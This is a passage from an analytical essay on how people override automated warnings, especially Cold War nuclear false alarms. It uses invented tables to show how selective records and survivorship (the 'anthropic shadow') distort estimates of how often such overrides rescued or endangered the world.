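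### About thirty command centres

Occasionally a source describes what the whole group did, not only its most interesting member. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to the command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the Soviet Union's land-based nuclear missiles. Podvig, who takes the incident from Yarynich's 2003 book, says the order reached about thirty centres, from the central command post down to individual divisions. One division-level centre obeyed and put its unit on alert. All the others recognised the order as a mistake and did not follow the standard procedure.

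That makes about 29 overrides and one missed override. The officers involved are not well known, because the order raised readiness but could not launch anything, and Podvig does not count the episode as a true accident.

The centre that obeyed also shows part of the counterfactual, which is unusual. Its unit went on alert, and Podvig reports no harm from it. Any one of the other centres could probably have obeyed with the same result, so each override made little or no difference on its own. Together, the overrides may have mattered more, because the United States might have noticed if all the missile forces had gone on alert at once.

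In this episode, about 97 percent of the centres refused to follow a false automatic order, which suggests that Soviet officers deferred less to machines than Petrov thought. According to the obituary, he believed that most of his comrades would have confirmed the launches. The refusals give some support to Podvig's view that somebody else would have caught the 1983 alarm.

The comparison is loose, though. An unexpected alert order is easier to doubt than a computer that reports five launches with its highest reliability rating. The centres may also have telephoned one another, in which case the 29 refusals represent far fewer independent judgments. And the fault tested only whether officers would reject a false order. Officers who readily ignore orders might also ignore a genuine one, but there is no such case to count.

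### How far a record can mislead

The invented operator in the first section overruled her system 200 times. Suppose two people later try to judge those overrides, one using newspaper stories and the other using accident inquiries. The recording rates below are also invented.

| Result | True number | Newspapers record | Cases in newspapers | Inquiries record | Cases in inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
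| Rescue | 30 | 50% | 15 | 5% | 1.5 |
| Harmful override | 50 | 4% | 2 | 60% | 30 |
| Override without effect | 120 | 0.5% | 0.6 | 0.5% | 0.6 |
| Total | 200 | | 17.6 | | 32.1 |
| Share that are rescues | 15% | | 85% | | 5% |

(The fractions are averages. In practice each reader would have a whole number of cases.)

The newspaper reader would think that the operator was nearly always right to intervene, and the inquiry reader would want to take away her override button. Every case in both files could be accurate, and the direction of the error would still depend on who keeps the record.

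If *a*, *b* and *c* are the recording rates for rescues, harmful overrides and overrides without effect, then

recorded share of rescues = 30*a* / (30*a* + 50*b* + 120*c*).

When the three rates are equal, they cancel and the recorded share is 15 percent, the true figure. A record of only 1 percent of her overrides, chosen without regard to the outcome, would therefore be small but fair on average. The newspapers contain half of all her rescues and are badly misleading. The bias depends on how much more likely one kind of case is to enter the record than another.

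A reader who knew that ratio could use it to correct the newspaper count. The newspapers have 15 rescues and 2 harmful overrides, or 7.5 rescues for each harmful override. Rescues were 12.5 times as likely to be recorded, and 7.5 divided by 12.5 is 0.6, which matches the true numbers, 30 and 50. But a reader who guessed that rescues were only twice as likely to be recorded would conclude that the operator made almost four rescues for every harmful override. If she guessed that they were 100 times as likely, she would conclude that there was one rescue for every thirteen harmful overrides. Both conclusions are consistent with the same 17 stories, so the stories can't show which guess is right.

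Combining the two files would solve only part of the problem. Together they would contain 16.5 rescues and 32 harmful overrides. This is close to the true proportion, but with other recording rates it might not be. The combined file would also contain only about one of the 120 overrides without effect, which make up 60 percent of the total. It would therefore provide almost no data on how much time and trouble the operator's interventions took.

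Newspapers probably distort the size of rescues as well as their number, since a story about a prevented war spreads further than one about a prevented minor injury. The distortion in size could matter as much as the distortion in number. In the extreme case, when a failed override would have killed the people who might have written about it, the record can contain only successes.

### The case for studying ordinary success

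Safety researchers have long complained about records that resemble the inquiry file. James Reason, a British psychologist whose work on human error influenced accident investigation in many industries, argued in *The Human Contribution* (2008) that his field had studied people mainly as a hazard and paid far less attention to them as heroes, whose adjustments and recoveries rescue failing systems. In an earlier article, *Human error: models and management* (2000), he observed that organisations try to reduce variation in how people work, although the ability to vary what they do also lets people cope with surprises.

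Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, made a broader version of the argument in *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014). He argues that procedures never fit every situation, so workers adjust them constantly, and that the same kind of adjustment usually makes the work succeed and occasionally makes it fail. The usual approach, which he calls "Safety-I", defines safety as having few things go wrong. If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, people who take this approach study the one failure and ignore the 9,999 successes. They also tend to assume that the failure had a special cause, such as a departure from procedure, which Hollnagel thinks is a mistake. "Safety-II" means studying how things normally go right.

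Investigators who look only at accidents cannot tell whether departing from procedure is more dangerous than following it, because they also need to know how often people depart from it overall. Suppose inquiries find that nurses had departed from a dosing rule before 30 percent of serious medication accidents. If nurses depart from the rule on 30 percent of all occasions, departures are no more dangerous than compliance. If they do so on only 10 percent of occasions, an accident is nearly four times as likely after a departure as after compliance.

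So Hollnagel is right that we need to study successes, but they do not necessarily favour people who depart from the rules. A shortcut can be harmless 999 times and fatal the next. A good outcome after an adjustment does not show that the adjustment helped, and a sympathetic observer could easily mistake an override that had no effect for a rescue. Studying what goes right therefore requires counterfactuals as much as studying what goes wrong does.

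Reason's examples include the Apollo 13 crew, who got home after an explosion on the way to the Moon, and the pilots who crash-landed an airliner at Sioux City in 1989 after losing their normal flight controls. These cases can show how experts improvise, but they are famous recoveries, so they passed the same filters as Petrov's case. Collecting more of them would offset the failures recorded by inquiries only by adding more of the rescues that newspapers report.

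Hollnagel's ordinary adjustments are closer to the evidence that the operator's critics and admirers both lack. These adjustments leave so little paperwork that counting them usually requires someone to watch routine work or design a system that records them automatically. Bennett credits the study of incidents as well as accidents with considerable success in airline safety and anaesthesia, where near misses are frequent enough to study. The same approach would not work in nuclear command, because events are too rare and too many people have a reason to hide them.

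## What can be inferred from a record kept only by survivors

Newspapers and accident inquiries leave out many overrides, but a researcher could in principle find them later. Some failures would leave nobody to search. If a Soviet officer had confirmed a false alarm and the resulting war had killed everyone, no historian would write about his mistake.

### Two kinds of filter

A reporting filter keeps cases out of the record even though people who could have recorded them survive. Secrecy and a preference for good stories are both reporting filters. Open archives or officers willing to talk can restore some of the missing cases.

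When only survivors keep the record, the survival filter removes record keepers as well as cases. Wald could correct for the missing bombers because he was on the ground and his example included the number that had taken off. If the investigators had instead flown in the planes and left nobody at the base, every investigator able to write a report would have found that his own plane had always come back. No archive could correct this, because the archive wouldn't exist in the histories that are missing from it.

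A record can be limited by which of its subjects survived or by whether its keeper did, and the two limits are easy to confuse. Someone who interviews living pilots about the times they overruled an instrument will hear nothing from the pilots who died doing so. But the interviewer was never in danger and can ask crash investigators about those pilots.

In nuclear warning, survivorship bias mostly hides missed overrides, in which officers accept a false alarm and their country launches. Survivors can read about false alarms that somebody caught, but if an uncaught one had killed everyone, nobody would be left to read about it.

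### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this filter makes the past look safer than it was. "Anthropic" reasoning takes account of the fact that observers can find themselves only where observers can exist. The simplest version of their argument concerns one possible catastrophe in some stretch of the past, and uses these symbols:

- *P* is the probability that the catastrophe happens.
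- *Q* is the probability that humans survive it if it does.
- *B*₁ is the hypothesis that it did not happen, and *B*₂ that it did.
- *E* is the evidence that we exist today.

Our existence is compatible with two kinds of history. Either there was no catastrophe, which has probability 1 − *P*, or there was one and humans survived it, which has probability *PQ*. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the probability that a catastrophe lies in our past, given that we are here:

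Pr(*B*₂ | *E*) = *PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

Suppose *P* and *Q* are both 0.1 for 10,000 planets like Earth. The catastrophe misses 9,000 of them and strikes 1,000, of which 100 still have inhabitants afterwards. Of the 9,100 inhabited planets, 100 were struck, or about 1.1 percent. Inhabitants who took that share as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of about nine.

Ćirković and colleagues define the overconfidence parameter, η = (1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*, as the ratio of an event's true probability to its apparent probability. *P* is the probability that the event happens, and *Q* is the probability that humans survive it if it does. In their example, a volcanic eruption with a *P* of 0.5 and a *Q* of 0.1 gives an η of 5.5. As *Q* approaches zero, η grows without limit, and they conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain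 to wipe us out.

This would undermine some reassuring arguments. The physicists Hut and Rees argued that particle accelerators were safe because cosmic rays had struck the Earth and Moon at far higher energies for 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody could have observed any other outcome. They also say that the shadow needs its own correction, in addition to any for the ordinary loss of evidence, such as the erosion of old craters.

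### Survival as evidence

The formula correctly describes what survivors would typically find in their past for a known value of *P*. But people who consult history are trying to estimate *P*. The philosopher Teruji Thomas bases his critique on this difference. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he argues that a long period of survival is itself evidence that deadly events are rare, and that this exactly cancels the bias.

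An invented example shows the cancellation. History has 20 periods, each with the same unknown probability *P* of a disaster, and humans have a 10 percent chance of surviving each disaster. The survivors' records show two disasters. The two hypotheses to compare are that *P* is 10 percent and that it is 50 percent.

| What the survivors learn | Hypothesis it favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
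| Humans survived all 20 periods | 10 percent | 23,600 to 1 |
| Given that they survived, there were two disasters | 50 percent | 15 to 1 |
| Both facts together | 10 percent | 1,570 to 1 |

Once we take survival for granted, two disasters suggest a dangerous planet. If *P* were 50 percent, the few planets that survived would mostly be ones that had happened to suffer only about two disasters. If *P* were 10 percent, most surviving planets would have had none. The factor of 5.5 comes only from this comparison of disaster counts among survivors. But a planet with a 50 percent risk would almost never have survived 20 periods, and leaving that out is a form of base-rate neglect.

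Treating the disasters as two heads in 20 tosses of a biased coin gives the same combined figure, 1,570 to 1. The chance of surviving two disasters is 0.1 × 0.1 whatever *P* is, so it cancels out of the comparison. Survivors can therefore use the observed frequency of disasters, one in ten, as their estimate of *P*, though it is rough with only 20 periods, as it would be with 20 coin tosses.

Thomas applies the same reasoning to catastrophes that nobody could survive. A coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row probably has a very low chance of heads. Zero is probably a slight underestimate of that chance, but only because the chance can't be lower than zero.

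Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) reached the same conclusion earlier, using a hypothetical catastrophe that kills nobody but sometimes turns the sky permanently from blue to green. People who still have a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate suggests. But once they have counted those catastrophes, the colour of their sky gives them no reason to adjust their estimate of the rate. If extinction is different, the reason must be that the dead can't make observations.

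The commenter Jonas Moss replied that this does make a difference, because we never see the histories that ended and so must take survival as given. He later withdrew the argument, but taking survival as given is sometimes right. A researcher who looks for ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns little from finding that none had a fatal heart attack before 100, because he chose only people who had reached that age. If he had chosen ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, he would have learned a lot. The question is whether our own existence works like the researcher's search.

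### Reasoning from one's own existence

Thomas's main argument that survivors can count their survival as evidence of low risk involves a historian on Mars. She studies the Earth from a planet with no risk of extinction, so her existence never depended on what happened on Earth. She can clearly count the Earth's survival as evidence that the risk was low. A historian on Earth has the same facts about volcanoes, dates and survivors. The only thing he knows that she doesn't is that he is the one on Earth, and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes.

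Crisford argues that a person who refuses to learn from survival will make terrible decisions. In the example, a man picks one of two guns at random for Russian roulette. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. He survives the first round and has to play again. If survival had taught him nothing, he would have no reason to prefer the gun he just used. But players who keep the same gun have about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, while players who switch have about one chance in 1,000.

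A fuller answer depends on how you should reason from the fact that you exist, and philosophers disagree about this. Two assumptions dominate the debate. Under the **self-sampling assumption**, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who actually exist. Under the **self-indication assumption**, you should also consider a world more likely the more people it contains, other things equal.

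Jessica Taylor (2023), in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, applied the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions to the Cold War. She imagined that it carried either a 99 percent or a 10 percent risk of extinction, with equal prior probability, and that a billion people lived before it and another billion would live after it if humanity survived. Before learning when they live, people who accept self-sampling give the high-risk hypothesis a probability of 50 percent, while those who accept self-indication give it 43.6 percent because high-risk worlds tend to contain fewer people. Once they learn that the Cold War is over, both groups favour the low-risk hypothesis by 90 to 1, because every remaining possible world has two billion people.

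The strongest case for an anthropic shadow relies on there being many inhabited worlds. Ember Reed argues in *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* (2022) that if many versions of Earth exist, some will get through the nuclear age by luck, and most people will live on those. Reed assumes that a nuclear war leaves 5 percent of the population alive. Even if 95 percent of Earths had such a war, 51 percent of people would still live on one that hadn't, so we shouldn't be surprised to be among them.

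But an unsurprising observation can still be evidence. Suppose that all the Earths share one level of risk, either Taylor's 99 percent or her 10 percent. With self-indication, the odds stay at 90 to 1 in favor of the low risk. With self-sampling, people living after the Cold War are about 1 percent of everyone under the high risk and 47 percent under the low risk, so the odds are still about 48 to 1. They fall to even only if we limit the comparison to people at the same stage of their planet's history. Crisford identified this restriction as the one that preserves the anthropic shadow, but he considers it arbitrary because it isn't clear what "the same stage" would mean on another planet.

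Thomas relies on neither assumption. He holds that beliefs should normally match known chances, a principle he defended in *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021), and he admits that the surrounding theory is contentious. Still, the shadow argument fails under both leading assumptions and under his own view, and succeeds only with a very particular choice of comparison group. It would be reasonable to give the argument some weight, but not to multiply every historical risk by η.

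### What an unbroken run of catches shows

Suppose the record contains ten false alarms, and somebody caught all of them in time. Under one invented hypothesis, each false alarm has a 50 percent chance of going uncaught and starting a war. Under another, the chance is 1 percent. After each war, record keepers remain with probability *Q*. The table gives the odds in favour of the safer hypothesis.

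| *Q* | If survival tells us nothing (the shadow) | If survival counts as evidence (Thomas, Taylor) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 926 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 to 1 | 926 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 55 to 1 | 926 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 560 to 1 | 926 to 1 |
| 1 | 926 to 1 | 926 to 1 |

When *Q* is zero, someone who accepts the shadow learns nothing from an unbroken record, because survivors could have no other kind. As *Q* rises, a failure is more likely to leave survivors who could record it, so a record without failures is more informative. The two views differ very little once record keepers would probably have survived a failure.

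Even on the critics' view, the run is limited evidence. Ten catches are 926 times as likely under a 1 percent failure rate as under a 50 percent rate, but only 2.6 times as likely as under a 10 percent rate. Someone worried that one false alarm in ten would lead to war should find the run only mildly reassuring.

Ten false alarms without a war also can't show how much any one person contributed to that outcome. They are evidence only that the officers, radars and commanders together usually caught mistakes.

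### Where the filter applies

A nuclear war in 1983 would probably have left many people alive, some of them with archives. A review, *Extinction of the human species* (2025), notes that only some global catastrophes would end in extinction. If *Q* was 0.9 and the risk of war was 10 percent, the formula gives an apparent risk of 9.1 percent, only slightly below the actual 10 percent.

Reed's calculation uses the same formula, but *Q* is the share of the population that remains rather than the probability that anyone does. With *Q* at 0.05, the apparent risk falls from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent. A believer in the shadow therefore has to decide whether the number of survivors matters or only whether there are any. A few surviving historians would be enough for a record to exist. Taylor also passes on an argument from Michael Vassar, another participant in these debates, that survivors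 of a nuclear war would rebuild. If such wars were likely, most people would therefore live after one and find its traces, but we find none.

Survivors might still not know how the war began. A historian in an undamaged country would know that missiles had been launched, but the bunker at Serpukhov-15, its log and the officers on duty might all be gone. The survivors' record would then omit the missed override. This is a drastic reporting filter, and declassification could not undo it.

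The survival filter does not affect most overrides. When a doctor wrongly dismisses a drug alert, the patient may die, but the hospital and its records remain. When a judge departs from a bail score and the defendant commits a crime, the court still has the file. In these cases *Q* is 1, so the formula returns *P* and no correction is needed. Any gaps in these records come from what people failed to write down, collect or compare.

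## The dispute over how close the nuclear near misses came

Specialists have studied the known nuclear incidents closely and still disagree about how easily they could have started a war. Ten false alarms that ended without a war are reassuring if none of them could easily have started one, but worrying if several could.

### Three readings of the same record

Lewis and colleagues argue that the world has been lucky. Their Chatham House report covers 13 incidents, from the Soviet shipment of nuclear missiles to Cuba in 1962 to the 2001–2002 standoff between India and Pakistan over Kashmir. They conclude that the risk of inadvertent nuclear use is higher than most people thought. They also doubt that fear of retaliation fully explains why no such use occurred. On several occasions, they write, individuals "saved the day", often by disobeying protocol. They ask how long human judgment can keep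 favouring caution.

Bruno Tertrais, a French security analyst, does not think luck explains why nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945. In *“On the brink”—really?* (2017), he reviewed the alleged nuclear crises and technical incidents of that period and found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of the weapons had behaved prudently. He places the incidents somewhere between "not-so-close" and "very distant".

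Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the Chatham House report, focuses more on the people who interpret the incidents. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he argues that officials and scholars are overconfident about managing nuclear crises because they have failed to learn from past ones. When they credit a peaceful outcome to deterrence or good management, they overlook the role of luck, and the next crisis looks more controllable than it is. His main new evidence comes from France, where he finds some sources of this overconfidence especially acute.

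The word "luck" can mislead here, because an officer's good judgment may be skill on his part and still be luck for everyone else if the next man on the roster would have judged differently. Lewis and Tertrais both credit careful people, but they disagree over whether the nuclear organisations reliably put such people in the right places or whether a few individuals made up for the organisations' mistakes.

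Kalanyos (2026), in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, a student paper on the 1983 war scare, found that experiences of nuclear luck can make leaders more careful rather than complacent. But leaders can learn only from luck they know about, and Bennett notes that Western leaders did not realise at the time how seriously the Soviet leadership took Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983. The scares leaders noticed may have made them cautious while the ones they missed left them confident, so Kalanyos and Pelopidas could both be right.

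### Why the lists have different lengths

Compilers disagree about how many near misses there were, mostly because they count different things. Bennett keeps two lists. The first has 12 contexts in which leaders seriously considered using nuclear weapons. A case qualifies if a top leader did any of the following:

- advocated nuclear use in a high-level meeting about the use of force;
- ordered a study of nuclear use, or of plans for it, during a crisis;
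- asked another state for help or approval;
- authorised a specific use, even if someone later reversed the order;
- raised the alert level of nuclear forces in a crisis.

His second list covers possible accidental or unauthorised use. He counts thirteen contexts, although the list has fourteen. They include false alarms, coups that disrupted control of the weapons, military units that considered nuclear use in combat without orders from above, and the sending of nuclear-armed forces into a battle or crisis zone.

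Bennett includes the Berlin crisis of 1961 because aides briefed President Kennedy on a plan for a nuclear first strike and he followed up with detailed questions. Lewis and colleagues leave it out because they study misjudgment, and they think deliberate hedging by both sides drove the escalation. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) takes a broader approach and collects 60 incidents, including the Second World War, the only nuclear war so far.

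| List | What qualifies | Entries | From the Cuban missile crisis | Petrov's alarm | June 1980 alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | Near use through misjudgment | 13 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Bennett, first list | Leaders considered use | 12 | 1 | No | No |
| Bennett, second list | Possible accidental or unauthorised use | 13 (14 printed) | 2 | No | No |
| Baum and colleagues | Incidents that might have led to nuclear war | 60 | Several | Yes | Yes |

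Definitions do not fully explain why the counts differ. Petrov's alarm is missing from Bennett's list, although it apparently reached the Soviet General Staff and so seems to meet his own test for false alarms. Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016) had one case fewer than the institute's report from two years earlier.

Most entries on any of these lists have little to do with overriding a machine. British ships carried nuclear weapons to the Falklands in 1982, for example, but no warning system prompted anyone to fire them. Only four of the 13 cases in the 2014 report began with a false report from a warning system, in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995. Forden gives the same number in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, writing that American and Russian missile crews have each come close to launching twice since the late 1970s. Any general lesson about overruling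 nuclear warning systems therefore depends on about four well-known cases.

### Turning incidents into probabilities

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman compares each year of nuclear deterrence since 1955 to the toss of a coin that lands heads if a nuclear war happens. The first 66 tosses all came up tails. Like an unbroken run of caught alarms, this record rules out only a very high risk. A coin with a 1 percent chance of heads would produce it about half the time, and one with a chance of one in 100 million would produce it almost always. Those two risks are very different. At 1 percent a year, a child born today would more likely than not see a nuclear war in their lifetime.

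Hellman treats a near miss as evidence of a higher risk, even if no disaster followed. He borrows the method from engineering and illustrates it with the Concorde. Its first fatal crash was in July 2000, when a tyre burst, debris ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the plane went down. Concorde tyres had already been failing 10 to 100 times as often as those on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the Concorde failures had pierced a fuel tank. Engineers could have estimated the chances of the last two steps from fires on other aircraft. Hellman applies the same reasoning to how far past crises went towards war, and he estimates a current risk of roughly 1 percent a year.

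The method works less well for nuclear war because nobody has seen the last steps happen and because one crisis dominates the record. Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at "between one in three and even". Spread over 66 years, a one-in-three chance in 1962 amounts to about 0.5 percent a year, which is half of Hellman's figure before counting any other incident. But Kennedy was guessing. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, allows that Kennedy may have been too pessimistic and asks how serious the threat was. Kennedy also didn't know about some of the worst dangers, including an incident aboard a Soviet submarine. Bennett thinks Kennedy's estimate was roughly in line with the risk from that incident, but if the estimate was right, it was partly by accident, because Kennedy had never heard of the incident.

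Baum and colleagues built a more complete model but did not put numbers in it. In their model, a state's inclination to use nuclear weapons rises with tension and false alarms, and the state attacks if that inclination crosses a threshold. Nobody knows either level exactly, so the model treats both as ranges of possible values, and the probability of war is the probability that the inclination exceeds the threshold. They then divide the ways a war could begin into 14 scenarios, such as a technical fault that looks like an attack or a conventional war that escalates, and assign each historical incident to a scenario.

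To get an answer from such a model, a user needs two numbers for each scenario:

annual rate of nuclear war = Σ (times per year the scenario begins × probability that it then leads to war).

The list of incidents can supply the rate of false alarms, but historians dispute the chance that each one would have led to war. Suppose there were ten serious false alarms in 40 years, or 0.25 a year. If each had a 4 percent chance of leading to war, false alarms alone would produce Hellman's 1 percent annual risk. If the chance was 0.1 percent, they would produce an annual risk of 0.025 percent. Baum and colleagues did not try to estimate how close the incidents came because experts disagree, and they cite Lewis and Tertrais as examples of the opposing views. Their caution is justified, but it means that the largest collection of incidents has no estimate of how dangerous any of them was.

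### Vasili Arkhipov and submarine B-59

In late October 1962, American destroyers enforcing the naval quarantine of Cuba dropped small practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Blanton, Burr and Savranskaya (2012), in *The underwater Cuban Missile Crisis*, trace the confrontation to a failure to communicate the surfacing procedure. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought he was under attack and could not tell whether a war had begun.

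Accounts of what happened next differ. In Bennett's version, Savitsky ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov was reportedly the only one of the three senior officers to argue against using it at first, but he persuaded Savitsky, who needed his agreement, to surface and ask Moscow for orders. Hellman mentions only two officers, one for using the torpedo and one against. Baum and colleagues attribute the story of a narrowly averted launch to a 2002 book by Mozgovoi, a Russian journalist, whose main witness was Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard B-59. They contrast this with a 2007 article by Svetlana Savranskaya, in which Arkhipov helped calm the captain down but the submarine was never close to firing.

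Even the dramatic versions describe an order to ready the torpedo, not to fire it. Readying a weapon while a crew decides whether a war has started may be a precaution as well as a threat. On this evidence, Savitsky plausibly gave such an order in anger or fear, but it is much less certain that he would have fired. Orlov's recollection, published 40 years later, is weak evidence for anything more exact.

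Hellman nevertheless suggests a probability of around 25 percent that the crew would have used the torpedo, because one of the two officers wanted to. One way to reach that number is to assume that both had to agree and that each had an even chance of favouring firing, which gives 0.5 × 0.5. This treats their decisions as independent, but officers in the same hot submarine, who hear the same explosions and answer to the same captain, may well come to share a view. If the second officer usually went along with the captain, the probability would be closer to 50 percent. It would be much lower if Arkhipov usually won such arguments, a possibility Bennett raises, and near zero if Savranskaya is right.

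Arkhipov's case may not count as an override, because he did not reject a machine's output or depart from a fixed rule. If Savitsky needed his agreement, Arkhipov was following procedure when he withheld it. The case is good evidence for requiring several people to agree before anyone uses a nuclear weapon. Popular accounts often tell Arkhipov's story alongside Petrov's, but it is not evidence about people who overrule automated warnings.

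Disobedience appears elsewhere in the record. Hellman describes a British general who refused an order from his American superior at Pristina airport in Kosovo in 1999 because he feared it would lead to fighting with Russian troops. That was closer to an override, though he was refusing another person's order.

If the dramatic account of B-59 is true, however, Arkhipov may have made more difference than Petrov did. A Soviet launch in 1983 required several more decisions after Petrov's, while few safeguards remained on B-59. Podvig explains that crews had custody of naval nuclear weapons once they were aboard, and that Soviet weapons did not yet have devices to block unauthorised use. Bennett adds that a submarine commander could use them without a code from Moscow if two sailors turned their launch keys together.

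A nuclear torpedo would not necessarily have started a general war. Nobody knows how American commanders would have responded to a nuclear explosion among their ships. In a list of close calls, it is easy to confuse the probability of a nuclear detonation with the probability of a nuclear war.

Recent scholars have focused less on individual officers. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, treats organisational malfunction as a possible cause of inadvertent war, since people at many levels of both militaries could affect events. Glaeser (2025), in *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, examines how relations between institutions pushed two governments to the brink of nuclear war over fairly minor gains. Bennett counts twelve incidents in the Cuban missile crisis alone that might have led to unintended nuclear use, and Arkhipov could have dealt with at most one of them.

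### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Data from an exercise had somehow entered the live system. Documents edited by William Burr for the National Security Archive in 2020, and cited by Travaglini, concern NORAD's conclusion that an attack was under way, eight minutes after its screens had shown 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. Kimball (2019) writes in an anniversary article for the Arms Control Association that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert and the president's emergency command plane took off.

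This alarm should trouble anyone who wants to rely on later safeguards, because the first safeguard failed. The operators had seen false warnings before, but this one showed a realistic attack, with missiles heading for command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the warning did not look like a local glitch because it had appeared in several places. But those places were all displaying the same false data, so their agreement was almost no evidence of an attack. "It told the rest of us we were about to be hit", a congressional investigator recalled to UPI (2019). The alarm ended when officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found that they had detected nothing.

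Even the cause remains somewhat unclear. In the Archive's account, it was the routine testing of an overworked computer, but Bennett, like Lewis and colleagues, says it was an exercise tape. NORAD's commander later said that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

Officials blamed a faulty computer chip for three more false alarms in May and June 1980. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the June alarms from sources that include a memo the defence secretary sent to President Carter on 7 June and talking points prepared at NORAD in July. Podvig warns that the accounts differ. Sources also disagree about the call that woke Carter's adviser Brzezinski. The National Security Archive dates it to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980 and says the report was of 2,200 missiles. This seven-month discrepancy over one of the best-known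 phone calls of the Cold War is a reason to be wary of precise stories about less famous ones.

A Senate report by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater examined these alarms in October 1980. An opinion article on Warrior Maven, a defence website, draws on the report to argue that claims of a near miss are "greatly exaggerated". That is defensible if it means only that nobody was about to launch, since no launch could have happened without the president. But if Brzezinski was about to call Carter, the alarm was minutes from reaching the president, and the only safeguard left would have been Carter's own hurried decision, based on information that NORAD itself had believed.

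The American files also contain less dramatic alarms. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon misidentified an object in space as a submarine-launched missile, and commanders held a conference call to assess the threat. The National Security Archive has published documents on such calls between 1977 and 1980, and they come closer to a full count of cases than any collection of famous scares. No comparable Soviet collection is public.

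### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It climbed to about 1,500 kilometres on a course towards the North Pole, and a Russian radar on the Kola peninsula picked it up. Chatham House reports that the rocket's radar signature closely resembled an American submarine-launched missile's. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators. The rocket was much larger than any launched from that site before.

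The Russian news agency Interfax added to the confusion by reporting that the missile defence system had shot the object down. It withdrew the story about an hour later. Russia had no missile defence system in the area.

In the popular version, President Boris Yeltsin then turned to his nuclear briefcase and had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (Russia Matters, 2020) quotes a former CIA official who called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", but questions that judgment. The Nuclear Museum's website describes it as the only known time that a Russian leader activated the briefcase. A US European Command history page says that Russian submarine commanders received orders to prepare for retaliation, but adds that reports differ greatly on how close Yeltsin came to authorising an attack. James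 Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress in 1996 that the rocket had caused "some sort of alert", but not a full strategic one.

Most of the drama depends on Yeltsin's statement the next day that he had used the briefcase. Podvig's doubts about that statement, described in an earlier section, rest partly on an oral history workshop that Pelopidas wrote up in 2015 and a message from Bruce Blair about the demonstration of the terminal a day later. Pelopidas and Blair had both spent years warning that nuclear weapons are more dangerous than officials admit, so neither had an obvious motive to play the incident down, which makes their evidence more persuasive than it would be from a defender of the system.

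Even if Yeltsin did open the briefcase, under the standard procedure he and his commanders could at most have sent the preliminary command, which makes a launch possible without ordering one. There is no account of them sending it. The Cold War was also over, and Chatham House has compared the incident with those of 1983 partly because the political climate was so different.

The event shows how quickly a rescue story can grow around an uncertain fact. NTI's *Russian President alerted of a nuclear missile heading toward Russian soil* dates the launch to June 1995 and says that Yeltsin "defied protocol" because he did not believe that America would attack. No known protocol required him to launch. If he never used the terminal, the story credits him with an override that did not happen. In that case, a rocket set off an alarm and then flew away from Russia, which is still a real failure of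 communication but a much less frightening one.

### Whether the safeguards would have failed together

The three positions differ on how likely a false alarm was to get through the remaining checks once it had passed one of them. Suppose three checks stand between a false alarm and a launch, and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail in 0.1 percent of alarms. Now suppose that in 5 percent of alarms something defeats all three at once, such as shared bad data or a political crisis that makes everyone expect an attack. All three then fail in about 5.1 percent of alarms, 51 times as often. Even if such shared failures occur in only 1 percent of alarms, all three checks fail in about 1.1 percent. Adding a fourth check that depends on the same data or is subject to the same expectation of attack would hardly help.

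Tertrais's optimism depends on this shared risk being small, while a worried reading of the record depends on it being substantial. The incidents support both. In 1979 several command posts received the same false picture, but the satellites and radars did not show an attack, and their data ended the alarm. Podvig, writing for Harvard's "Nuclear Crises Revisited" project, says Soviet operators' distrust of their own warning system helped reduce the danger, since people who distrust an alarm are slow to act on it. He also credits the shared belief that a nuclear war would begin only after a long crisis, which made a surprise attack seem implausible.

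Those two protections are both attitudes that officers at every level held at the same time, though Podvig does not emphasise this. In a quiet year, that makes a false alarm easy to dismiss at any level. In a real crisis, the expectation would reverse at every level, and an alarm that each officer would normally dismiss could look credible to all of them at once. Bennett makes a similar point about procedures, noting that in a crisis forces go on higher alert, decision times shorten and safeguards loosen. Most alarms in the record happened in calm periods, so they provide little evidence of how independent the safeguards would be in a crisis.

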